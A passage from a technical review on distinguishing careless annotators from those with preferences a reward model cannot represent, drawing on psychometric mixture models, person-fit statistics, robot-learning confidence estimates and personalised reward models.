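The dataset also had five attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree" and a simple sum. The number of checks a person passed correlated with the model's probability of attentiveness, but only at 0.11 to 0.20, depending on the trait. Uglanova and colleagues describe the link with outside indicators as strong, which overstates correlations of this size. Flaws in the checks may partly explain the low correlations. About 71% of people passed exactly four of the five checks and only 20% passed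 all of them, which suggests that many attentive people failed at least one.

The platforms differed more clearly. On Extraversion, the model classified 47.0% of MTurk participants as attentive, compared with 88.1% on Prolific. Counting anyone who passed at least four checks as attentive gives 85.6% and 96.9%. Nagelkerke's pseudo-R², a standard measure of how well the platform predicts the classification, averaged 0.224 for the model and 0.071 for the checks. Earlier research had also found the worst data on MTurk, so the difference supports interpreting the model's inattentive class as careless respondents. Uglanova and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove the model is the better measure.

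Someone with a sincere but unusual way of answering would also look careless on trait after trait. Such people can hardly account for half of the MTurk sample ending up in the careless class, but they could easily make up a few percent of that class. A competent minority of annotators might be no larger than that.

### Classes that appear because the attentive model is wrong

The algorithm assigns people to the "careless" class when the attentive model predicts their answers worse than the alternative does. It does not measure effort, and "careless" is the analyst's name for the class. Zhang and colleagues say this explicitly and describe theirs as "a residual class with minimal structure". The simulations by Uglanova and colleagues, like those of data cleaning, included no attentive people whom the attentive model describes incorrectly.

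Vogelsmeier, Uglanova and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates*, simulated some attentive responses that did not match the analyst's model of attentive responding. Their mixture model is for short questionnaires that people answer on their phones several times a day, and it lets a person switch between attentive and careless from one questionnaire to the next. In one simulation, 10% of the completed questionnaires were careless. The analyst's attentive model had a single trait, but in some of the attentive questionnaires, half of the items measured a second trait.

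When the two traits correlated at 0.8, the estimated careless share stayed within one percentage point of the truth. When they correlated at 0.4 and half of the questionnaires were affected, the estimate rose to 16%, and about 40% of the questionnaires classified as careless were attentive. The model gave these misclassified questionnaires a high probability of being careless, 0.88 on average. A second trait missing from the mixture model is similar to a feature missing from a reward model. By contrast, detection hardly suffered when the items still measured one trait but measured it less and less sharply over time, though estimation sometimes failed in the most extreme cases.

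Arias and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated answers to 14 extraversion items. When nobody was careless, their factor mixture wrongly flagged 0.4% of people if half of the items were reversed and 13% if all the items pointed the same way. The people flagged in the second case were mostly of average to high extraversion, and their sincere agreement looked like a habit of agreeing.

Arias and colleagues also applied the model to a Dutch panel, in which 5,928 people answered six items on optimism, three of them reversed. The model flagged 6.5% of them. After the researchers removed these people, the relation between the optimistic and pessimistic items strengthened from 0.62 to 0.90, and a single-trait model fitted the answers far better. They conclude that a few inconsistent respondents had made the items appear to measure two dimensions.

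However, some psychologists think optimism and pessimism are separate traits. Removing a minority of respondents for whom that is true would have improved the fit in the same way, because the attentive model assumed a single trait. Arias and colleagues concede that they can't be certain the flagged answers came from carelessness. They also warn that if the overall model is wrong, valid answers end up in the careless class.

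Exploratory models produce extra classes even more readily. Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011), in *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, simulated a single population in which items differed in discrimination. The Rasch model gives all items the same discrimination, and its mixture version needed more than one class to fit the data. Sen (2014) reported in *Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality* that one highly discriminating item was enough to create a second class.

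Sen asked whether the distribution of ability could do the same. The models assume a bell curve within each class, and a mixture of two bell curves can approximate many other shapes. Sen generated data from one population and recorded how often BIC correctly selected one class over two. The table gives the number of correct selections out of 50 datasets for ten-item tests.

| True distribution of ability | Mixture Rasch, 600 people | Mixture Rasch, 2,000 people | Mixture two-parameter, 600 people | Mixture two-parameter, 2,000 people |
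|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49 | 39 | 46 | 40 |
| Skewed | 41 | 22 | 29 | 6 |
| Uniform | 3 | 0 | 50 | 32 |
| Two peaks | 0 | 0 | 50 | 49 |

The errors were more frequent in larger samples, which give the algorithm more evidence that a single bell curve doesn't fit. Longer tests helped in many conditions, but even with 28 items the mixture Rasch model always split the two-peaked population. The two-parameter version handled two peaks but often failed when ability was skewed. AIC selected too many classes more often than BIC did. On real answers from 369 Korean students to 18 mathematics questions, BIC selected two classes of almost equal size under the mixture Rasch model and a single class under the two-parameter model.

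For annotators, the distribution most likely to be wrong is that of their agreement rates with the reward model. Suppose nobody is careless, but careful annotators agree with it at different rates because some of them value things it leaves out. If the analyst uses the two classes of the ten-pair example, with agreement rates of 0.8 for careful annotators and 0.5 for careless ones, agreement on fewer than about 66% of pairs counts as evidence of carelessness. A careful annotator who agrees on 60% has a 38% posterior probability of carelessness after 20 pairs, 77% after 40 and 99.8% after 100. The error grows with more data because the model has no class for careful annotators with lower agreement rates.

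### A third class for annotator B

The obvious remedy is to add the missing class. *General mixture item response models with different item response structures* describes a framework that lets the analyst specify a structurally different model for each class. In the ten-pair example, the added third class agrees with the reward model 80% of the time on pairs 1 to 5, but picks the shorter response 80% of the time on pairs 6 to 10, where the response the reward model favours is much longer. The prior probabilities are now 85% for the standard class, 10% for the careless class and 5% for the new class.

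B agreed on all of the first five pairs and none of the last five, so the third class predicts every pick correctly and gives B's picks a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. That is over a hundred times the probability under carelessness. A agreed on three of the first five and two of the last five, so the third class predicts six of A's ten picks correctly and gives them a probability of 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴, or 0.00042.

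| | Standard | Careless | Prefers short responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Annotator A | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Annotator B | 2% | 2% | 97% |

The model now separates the two annotators, although A's class remains uncertain. The exact prior for the new class matters little. If it were 1% instead of 5%, with the difference going to the standard class, B would still have an 85% probability of belonging to the new class. But the two-class model in effect sets this prior to zero, so no amount of evidence could raise that probability above zero.

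Even if nobody has considered length, an analyst can still find the class when many annotators judge the same pairs. Suppose 1,000 annotators judge these ten, and 5% of them prefer short responses. The two-class model predicts that an average of 0.2 annotators will make exactly B's ten picks, but about five will. An exploratory model that estimates separate pick probabilities for every class can use such excess matches to find the group. Someone then has to notice that the group disagrees with the majority on the pairs with long responses, and decide whether this reflects a preference for short responses or impatience with reading.

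Real preference data are seldom this rich. Sen and Cohen (2022), in *The Impact of Sample Size and Various Other Factors on Estimation*, found that mixture models for two-option answers needed more than 2,000 people for stable results, even on shorter tests, and even more people as the number of classes grew. MultiPref has only 227 respondents. Missing judgments are also a problem, since Sunbok Lee (2012), in *The Impact of Missing Data on the Dichotomous Mixture IRT Models*, found that missing answers can introduce spurious classes.

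Developers need less data if they describe classes by how they weigh features of the responses. A class with its own weight on length needs one extra parameter, whereas Rost's model needs a new difficulty for every pair. Developers can then combine evidence across annotators even when no two of them judged the same pair. This works only if the features include length, so developers must either list the right features or rely on a reward model that learns several types of preference to find them.

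## Robot experiments in which the missing preference is known

Developers rarely know what a reward model leaves out, so they can't easily check whether a method has correctly diagnosed an annotator's misfit. Robotics researchers can control what is left out by telling a person what to teach a robot arm and choosing whether the robot has a feature for it. They then test whether the robot detects a missing feature.

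*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced the approach for physical corrections, in which a person pushes a robot arm to correct its path. In 2020 Bobu and colleagues generalized it and added demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. Both papers report the push experiments with the same statistics, so those experiments count as evidence only once.

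### Inferring the objective and β together

The robot gives each path x a cost, C_θ(x) = θ·Φ(x). Φ(x) lists the path's totals on each feature, such as distance from the table, and θ lists the weights. The probability that a person demonstrates path x is

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−βC_θ(x)) / Σ exp(−βC_θ(x′)),

where the sum runs over all the paths the person could have chosen. With only two paths, and reward defined as negative cost, this is the β formula for pairwise comparisons.

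Earlier methods typically fixed β and learned only θ. Bobu and colleagues have the robot update a joint belief b about both:

new b(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × old b(θ, β).

They call β the robot's situational confidence. If some θ explains the demonstration well, the robot's belief concentrates on that θ at a high β. If none does, its belief spreads over every θ at low β, which they take as a sign that the hypothesis space is too small. The robot could stop and ask for clarification when the most probable β is below a threshold under every θ.

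They fix the length of θ at 1. Otherwise, doubling all the weights and halving β would change no prediction, and β values for different objectives would not be comparable. They approximate the sum with 1,500 sampled paths and consider 19 settings of θ and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

In an invented example, a robot's model includes two objectives, staying near the table and avoiding the laptop. Path A has a penalty of 0 under the table objective and 1 under the laptop objective, and Path B has the reverse. Path C makes a detour around the person and has a penalty of 1 under both. β is either 3 or 0.1, and all four combinations of objective and β start out equally likely. The table lists the robot's belief in each combination after three demonstrations.

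| Paths demonstrated | Table objective, β = 3 | Laptop objective, β = 3 | Either objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| C, C, C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| A, B, C | 2% | 2% | 95% |

The person who chose C every time has a consistent aim that the robot can't represent. The person who chose each path once may have picked at random. The robot estimates a low β for both.

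### Demonstrations with and without the relevant feature

In the real experiments, 12 people guided a seven-jointed arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues calculated the robot's belief from single demonstrations and from all 12 together.

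When participants had to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β with the right θ. The other two came too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 still gave the right θ, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration. When participants had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread evenly over every θ at the lowest β. Combining the demonstrations strengthened this result.

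Two other scenarios were less clear. In one, the researchers changed the participants' starting position, so that some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from such a path, with high confidence, that the participant cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because the other paths ignored the laptop. A reward model could similarly mistake a preference for length for a preference for bullet points if it had a feature for bullet points but none for length, and long answers usually had more bullet points.

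In the last scenario, the robot had the right feature, but people didn't use it as the formula assumed. The lowest-cost way to stay near the table is to lower the cup to the tabletop at once and keep it there, but most people lowered it gradually. The one demonstration highlighted in the paper gave no clear answer, while all 12 together gave the right θ with a reasonably high β. This is the closest the experiments come to a noisy person with an adequate hypothesis space. But the participants weren't careless, since lowering a cup gradually is a sensible way to bring it close to a table.

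Combining people helped because they all had the same instructions. Annotators may want different things, so developers would need more answers from each annotator.

### Physical corrections

A push requires an immediate response, and the joint update is too slow for that. The robot therefore estimates β first. It works out how the push u changes the features it knows about, then finds the gentlest push u* that would have changed them by the same amount:

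β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here k is the number of dimensions in a push (seven for this arm) and λ is the weight on human effort. With λ at 1, a push with a squared size of 10 gets a β̂ of 7 if the gentlest equivalent push has a squared size of 9.5, but 0.5 if that size is 3. Someone who twists the robot's hand to level the cup may also lower the arm by accident. A direct downward push would have lowered it with less effort, so β̂ is low if the robot's reward model includes only distance from the table.

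The robot then changes its weights by

new θ = old θ − αp(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned),

where α is the step size and p is the probability that a known feature explains the push, given β̂ and the change in the features. At p = 1 this is the usual update for learning from corrections, and at p = 0 the robot ignores the push.

Calculating p requires knowing which values of β̂ to expect with and without the relevant feature. Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to correct the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person, with a single push each time the robot did the task. The researchers then recalculated β̂ for the same pushes with different features available to the robot. This isolates the effect of the features, because the person's care and skill are identical in both conditions.

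The average β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). β̂ was close to zero without the feature and varied widely with it. The researchers attribute that variation to differences in how well people made the correction. This F value implies that having the feature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂, so a single push is probably weak evidence of whether the robot has the feature. The researchers compare averages and do not report how many pushes a cutoff on β̂ would misclassify.

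They then tested the full method in a user study with 12 participants aged 18 to 30, none of whom had used the robot before. In the four tasks, the robot carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and either had or lacked the feature needed to interpret the correction. Each participant did every task with a robot that kept β fixed and with one that estimated it. Before each task, participants saw the robot's faulty path and the path they should teach it.

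The main measure was regret, the difference in features between the desired path and the path the robot took. When the feature was missing, regret was significantly lower with an estimated β (p = 0.001), and the weights fluctuated less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the two methods. In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with an estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on understanding or completing the task, which makes sense because the robot had learned to ignore some pushes without learning what they meant.

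Ignoring a puzzling push is sensible whether the person was clumsy or wanted something missing from the robot's model. The lower regret is therefore evidence that caution helps, but it doesn't test whether the method can tell these two causes apart, which is what developers of a reward model need.

### Situational confidence and person-fit indices

A person-fit index and situational confidence both measure whether any setting of the model makes a person's behaviour probable. An examiner fits θ to the examinee before calculating lz*, and the robot checks every θ it has. When the fit is poor, examiners usually blame the examinee, whereas Bobu and colleagues usually blame the model. In the ten-pair example, β̂ is zero for both annotators, so either explanation misdiagnoses one of them. Treating low β as a sign of a missing feature is wrong for annotator A, who flips a coin, and treating it as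 unreliability is wrong for annotator B, who dislikes long answers.

The two methods also set cutoffs differently. lz has a standard normal reference distribution for people who fit the model, while β has no universal scale. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated paths. For pushes, their method is more like a mixture model, because it compares β̂ with values they observed both with and without the relevant feature. Neither set of values comes from deliberately careless people, so a careless push with a low β̂ would look like a sign of a missing feature.

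### Crossing carelessness with a missing feature

The 2018 paper allows that a person making an odd correction may have meant "something else (or possibly nothing at all)", but none of its experiments distinguishes these two cases. The user study varied the learning method and whether the feature was missing, but not how careful people were. The experiment with recorded pushes provides evidence that a missing feature lowers β̂, but a low β̂ could have other causes.

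Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that their method can't separate a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong model of how people choose. The gradual lowering of the cup may be a mild example. The distinction can matter a great deal. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), the robot inferred rewards far less accurately when it wrongly assumed the β formula than when it knew the type of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a more reassuring theoretical result by Skalse and Abate (2023), who found that the β formula tolerates a range of specific errors in the model of the human, whereas assuming perfect choice tolerates none.

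A crossed design would vary both the participants' carelessness and whether the reward model includes the relevant feature. Researchers could ask half of the participants to work normally and the other half to work while distracted, then analyse everyone's choices with and without the feature. As with the recorded pushes, analysing the choices both ways needs no new data.

The probit model used earlier, in which noise and a missing feature can affect single choices identically, predicts the results of such an experiment. Suppose carelessness doubles the variance of a person's noise and the missing feature has a weight of 1. The table shows how strongly choices follow the modelled reward and how often people repeat their choice on pairs with equal modelled rewards.

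| | Reward coefficient | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, no missing feature | 100% | 50% |
| Careless, no missing feature | 71% | 50% |
| Careful, missing feature | 71% | 67% |
| Careless, missing feature | 58% | 61% |

The most important comparison is between careless people whose preferences the reward model can represent and careful people with a preference it lacks. A method that can't tell these groups apart can detect misfit but can't identify its cause. Careless people with a preference the model lacks also matter, because both causes of misfit may occur together. The researchers would have to check that distraction adds noise, since a hurried person might instead judge every response by its opening lines, which is a stable bias.

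### What later studies have added

Some of the later studies described below provide parts of the design, but none crosses carelessness with a missing feature. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a robot that helps a person steer an arm. The robot estimates β for each known goal and leaves the person in control if every β is low. In one test, a simulated arm moved towards a goal that was not among the known ones. A method that compared only the known goals soon gave a wrong one a probability close to 1, while β stayed low for all of them. In a study with 11 users, estimating β reduced effort and error on unfamiliar tasks compared with a standard method. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator pursuing a known goal might appear to have a new one, but they did not test this.

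In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) still list as an open problem how to tell human noise from a missing feature. More data can average out the noise, but collecting it is expensive and too slow when the robot has to respond after a few observations, so they recommend better models of human behaviour.

Researchers disagree about what the original studies assumed. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes them as attributing low confidence (a low β) to noisy or suboptimal human actions. Lourenço and colleagues instead attribute it to the robot's features, and they try to distinguish a missing feature from one that doesn't work in a new setting. For example, if a laptop has moved, the robot checks whether its existing laptop feature would explain the correction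 at the old position. They demonstrate this in a single simulated example without a noisy person and leave errors in the model of human choice to future work.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to measure noise separately. The researchers choose a reward and ask people to pursue it, so the hypothesis space is adequate by design and β reflects how well people carry out the task. They also find that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Developers could similarly ask annotators which response has fewer factual errors, using pairs for which the developers know the answer. An annotator with a high β on these pairs and a low β on ordinary comparisons may have a preference that the reward model lacks. But β may also be lower because ordinary comparisons are harder, since Ghosal and colleagues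 expect it to depend on task difficulty.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. When a feature varies widely across demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have failed to attend to it, and the demonstrations alone can't show which. The robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, these guided demonstrations raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average, while unguided ones lowered it by 0.018. However, the researchers told participants to care about all the relevant features, so the study included nobody who was indifferent to one.

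*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) extends this approach to pairwise comparisons. The robot tells the person which features to focus on, then sets β to zero for the others when it interprets the answer. In simulation, a prior that directed questions at the poorly taught features beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In both papers the robot starts with a list of candidate features, so a preference missing from that list has neither a weight nor a β.

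## Testing whether a richer reward model removes the misfit

If an annotator's choices fit a reward model badly because the model lacks a feature, adding that feature should make the annotator's new choices easier to predict. If the annotator clicked at random, no extra feature should help. Developers can fit a richer model to the annotator's choices and check whether it predicts new ones better than the original model did. A clear improvement is good evidence that the choices follow some pattern, but a lack of improvement is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because the richer model may lack the relevant feature too.

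### New choices from the same annotator

A richer model fits its training data at least as well as any simpler model it contains, whatever the data are. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and an annotator has judged fewer pairs than there are features, some set of weights will usually reproduce every choice. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, weights fitted to one annotator could reproduce thousands of choices made at random.

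*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of memorisation in LoRe, a method that gives each person their own weights on a few shared reward functions. LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of the choices in its training data but only 61% of the choices held out of training. A standard reward model with no personal weights correctly predicted 64% of the held-out choices.

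The held-out choices have to come from the same annotator, since a model can get better at predicting other people's choices without getting better at predicting this annotator's. They should also involve new prompts, because if a response appears in both training and test pairs, a model can memorise that the response tends to win.

The simpler model needs a fair chance as well. Suppose annotators A and B from the ten-pair example each judge ten more pairs of the same kind. A flips a coin again, and B again rejects every much longer response and accepts the rest. The table shows the average log-probability that three models give to the new choices, with values nearer zero being better. The original model gives every favoured response 0.8. The other two estimate agreement rates from the annotator's first ten choices, either one rate overall, which does the job of β, or separate rates for pairs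 with and without a much longer response. (Each estimate includes one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement, to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.)

| | Original model | One personal rate | Separate rates by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A (average over possible flips) | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Annotator B | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.15 |

Adding length to the model with one personal rate improves the fit a lot for B and worsens it slightly for A. But compared with the original model, the length model seems to fit A better too, because it accounts for A agreeing only about half the time. To avoid wrongly attributing a length preference to A, developers should estimate β for each annotator in both models.

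One annotator rarely supplies enough held-out choices for a reliable test. Suppose the richer model disagrees with the simpler one on a fifth of pairs and is right on 62.5% of those, which raises accuracy by five percentage points. Detecting this gain 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, takes about 490 held-out choices. In PRISM, a preference dataset with participants from 75 countries, the median participant has 15 choices in the published test set. Averaging over participants gives a more precise result, but it shows only whether people in general have preferences that the simpler model misses.

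### Patterns in the residuals

Before refitting, developers can look for signs of what the reward model leaves out. They can compute infit and outfit for items as well as people, by averaging over everyone who answered the item. *Measurement of critical health literacy in primary school pupils* treats values between 0.5 and 1.5 as acceptable. If many annotators reject a response that the reward model scores far above the alternative, the reward gap is probably wrong.

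Misfit can also be concentrated in one kind of prompt. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. This suggests the model does worse where people can reasonably disagree, but we can't infer anything about individual annotators from it.

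Yen's Q3 is the correlation, across people, between the residuals of two items. If one trait explains all the answers, it should be close to zero, and a common rule flags values above 0.20. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version*, a study of a nicotine questionnaire, found a highest value of 0.196 and concluded that the items were independent, but a slightly lower cutoff would have flagged that pair. A worked example in *Getting ready* first subtracts the average Q3, which is usually a little below zero because estimating a person's trait makes that person's residuals roughly cancel. The example's largest value is 0.39 and its average is −0.08, so the difference is 0.47, well above 0.20.

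In the earlier twenty-pair example, where a fifth of the annotators disliked long answers, Q3 is 0.53 between any two of the ten pairs whose favoured response is much longer. It falls to 0.25 if the minority is 5% of annotators, and to 0.12, below the cutoff, if the minority is 2%.

Residual factors combine evidence from many items. The analyst runs a principal component analysis on the standardised residuals, and the eigenvalue of the first component is the variation it accounts for, measured in items. In the health literacy study, a value below 1.5 counts as a sign of random noise. With the 2% minority, the ten long pairs give an eigenvalue of 2.1. Given enough annotators, this analysis can therefore find a group that no single Q3 value reveals.

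Neither method shows what caused the pattern. *Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice* notes that an omitted trait can make items dependent, and that dependence between items can be mistaken for an extra trait. *Measuring change in mathematics enjoyment* found a residual correlation between two negatively worded items but could not determine whether the wording or shared feelings of boredom caused it.

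Carelessness can produce structure too. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* notes that random answers weaken the correlations between items, while giving the same answer throughout strengthens them. In *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, the simulated careless respondents reversed their answers to negatively worded items, as if they had missed the word "not". Conversely, *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* notes that a logical respondent can look inconsistent. Someone of average height can deny being tall and deny being short, which a single-factor model handles badly.

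Differential item functioning means that an item behaves differently for groups of people who are equal on the trait. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, by Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, offers a counterpart for paired comparisons. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), the procedure tests whether preferences vary with recorded characteristics of the subjects, splits the subjects accordingly and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each subgroup. A difference between groups may still reflect carelessness, which *More than just noise* found to vary between university departments. A careless group's choices should be closer to 50–50 on every pair, whereas a group with different tastes should favour different responses. The method will miss a preference, such as a dislike of long answers, if it is unrelated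 to any recorded characteristic.

### Length in the ten pairs

Q3 and residual factors need many annotators to judge the same pairs. When each pair has a single label, developers can only compare one annotator's residuals with features of the responses. In the ten-pair example, B's residual is +0.2 on each of pairs 1 to 5 and −0.8 on each of pairs 6 to 10, where the favoured response is much longer, so the correlation with length is −1. A's five agreements are split three and two between the same sets, which is as even as possible. A's residuals therefore average −0.2 and −0.4, and their correlation with length is only −0.2.

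If B's five agreements were unrelated to length, the chance of all five falling in pairs 1 to 5 would be 1 in 252. That is fairly strong evidence for length if the developers named it in advance, but much weaker if they searched for a feature that fits. A feature that splits the ten pairs into random halves has a 1 in 126 chance of matching A's agreements exactly, in one direction or the other. Among 4,096 such features, about 33 would appear to explain A's coin flips perfectly.

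B is also unusually consistent. An annotator who acted on the same dislike four times out of five would typically agree on four of the first five pairs and one of the last five. A split at least that uneven in the same direction occurs by chance 10% of the time. Ten pairs are enough to suggest a feature to test on new choices, but not to establish that the annotator cares about it.

### Personal weights on shared features

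*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why describing responses in more detail may not remove the misfit. Suppose that in pooled data on three responses, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. A description too coarse to tell some of the responses apart misses this cycle. A more detailed description captures it, but no single set of scores can reproduce it.

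Dong and colleagues split the misfit into information that the description loses and conflict that no single score can remove. A more detailed description loses less information but exposes more of the conflict. In their experiments, the total misfit was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, although in principle a model can always ignore extra detail.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, make the reward personal. Person h gives response y to prompt x the reward

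r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

φ is a list of features that the model learns from everyone, and w_h contains the person's weight on each. For a new person, the features stay fixed and logistic regression estimates only the weights. The overall size of w_h plays the role of β, so with enough data the weights of someone who chooses at random should shrink towards zero.

They tested this on about 61,000 training pairs with simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as length or the number of adverbs, and always picked the response with the higher total. The model had to learn its own features without seeing these properties. After seeing ten choices from each of 500 new raters, it correctly predicted about 70% of their choices on the test pairs.

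A reward model with personal weights did no better than one without them when its features were learned from all raters' choices pooled together. Those features apparently hadn't captured what the raters disagreed about. If adding personal weights to an existing reward model brings no improvement, that doesn't mean the annotator was careless.

The simulated raters never made mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would perform with careless raters. The version tested with ten choices had 32 features, enough to fit almost any set of ten choices, even random ones. Barreto and colleagues also used eight or ten existing reward models as raters, keeping only pairs on which at least three disagreed with the majority. Their method matched or beat the baselines in most cases.

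Their theory gives a bound on the error in estimating how well a model will do across the population. For a fixed number of labels, this bound is smallest when each label comes from a different rater. Collecting labels this way makes diagnosis difficult, because checking one annotator requires many labels from that person.

### Ideal points and prototypes

A reward model with a single weight on length can represent a person who prefers longer answers or shorter ones, but not one who prefers medium ones. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing responses and people in the same learned space, where each person prefers the response closer to their own ideal point. The model treats each ideal point as a weighted average of a few prototypes so that it can learn from few choices. A second version averages prototype reward functions instead.

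They tested the second version on summaries of Reddit posts, labelled so that most users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes, PAL predicted 92.8% of the choices of users in the training data, and 91.6% for new users after ten choices each. A standard DPO model without personalisation predicted 58.9% and 55.4%.

This is very close to annotator B's problem, and the improvement is large. But because the labels followed summary length, the data included no careless choices. With two prototypes, the model fits only one number per person, so it could hardly memorise a coin-flipper's choices. If the prototypes were exact opposites, the model would probably place a coin-flipper near the middle, where the prototypes cancel out. A careful annotator who doesn't care about length would end up there too.

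PAL also predicted real people's choices between generated images more accurately than the best earlier model, PickScore, by 2.5 percentage points. The two models differ in other ways, so personal weights may not account for the whole gain.

### Mixtures of preference types

Another approach sorts people into types, each with its own reward function. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several such models.

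Suppose half of the annotators give three responses rewards of 4, 2 and 0, while the other half give all three a reward of 0. In the pooled data, the first response beats the second 69% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two rates would predict that the first beats the third 83% of the time, but the true rate is 74%. The annotators with zero rewards could be careful but indifferent, or they could be flipping coins. Adding a type for them removes the misfit in either case, so the better fit doesn't show that the original model was missing a real preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise assumes that everyone belongs to a type with a Bradley–Terry reward, and infers a new person's reward from a few choices. Under that assumption, a coin-flipper would count as someone whose reward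 is the same for every response.

The data must at least record which choices came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous choices can separate lasting disagreement from noise, or from a lack of preference hidden by a forced choice. Shirali and colleagues find that one extra choice from the same person for each label allows an approximate correction to DPO for mixed preferences.

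### Estimating the variation from hidden context

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, needs no annotator identities. Instead of one score, the model gives each response a distribution of scores, for example a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that response a beats response b is then

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)).

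A response that some annotators love and others hate should get a large σ. To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²),

so that 1 − r² estimates the share of variation that comes from hidden context.

The test used a dataset in which some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The model's input didn't show which question a label answered. r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on both together. A second version, which divides the scores into categories, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three sets. Both versions detected the mixture, but the values are comparable only within a version, since 0.53 was the first version's result on the mixed labels and the second version's result on the harmlessness labels alone.

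*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise choices alone cannot determine μ and σ, because multiplying both by the same positive number changes no prediction. r² avoids this problem because the multiplier cancels. But hidden context includes noise, so a low r² may come from either carelessness or a missing feature. The experiment varied only the question annotators answered, not how carefully they answered it, and the method gives no result for individual annotators.

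### Personal weights on real annotators' choices

The large gains from personal weights appear mostly with simulated or rule-based preferences. Eldagla and colleagues tested personal weights on real people's choices, using a model that splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They used PRISM and 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset, who have a median of 225 pairs each.

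Their model was about three percentage points more accurate than the standard reward model on Community Alignment, but the whole gain came from the shared part. Setting every personal part to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 points, well within the noise. The personal parts didn't help even when the analysis was restricted to users with at least 250 pairs. For new users, personal weights estimated from five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, and weights estimated from 50 pairs did not improve it.

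When Eldagla and colleagues added opposite preferences for two groups of users to PRISM's data, the model found them, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. This makes a simple failure of the method less likely, but they caution that real preferences may be weaker or take a form the model can't represent. Developers who relied on this model would have almost no basis for clearing an annotator with unusual tastes of inconsistency.

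The researchers also replaced all the labels with coin flips and refitted the model. Held-out accuracy fell to 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment, as expected for random answers. This is the closest any of these studies comes to including careless annotators, but because it randomized everyone's labels, it doesn't show whether the model could pick out a few people answering at random among careful ones.

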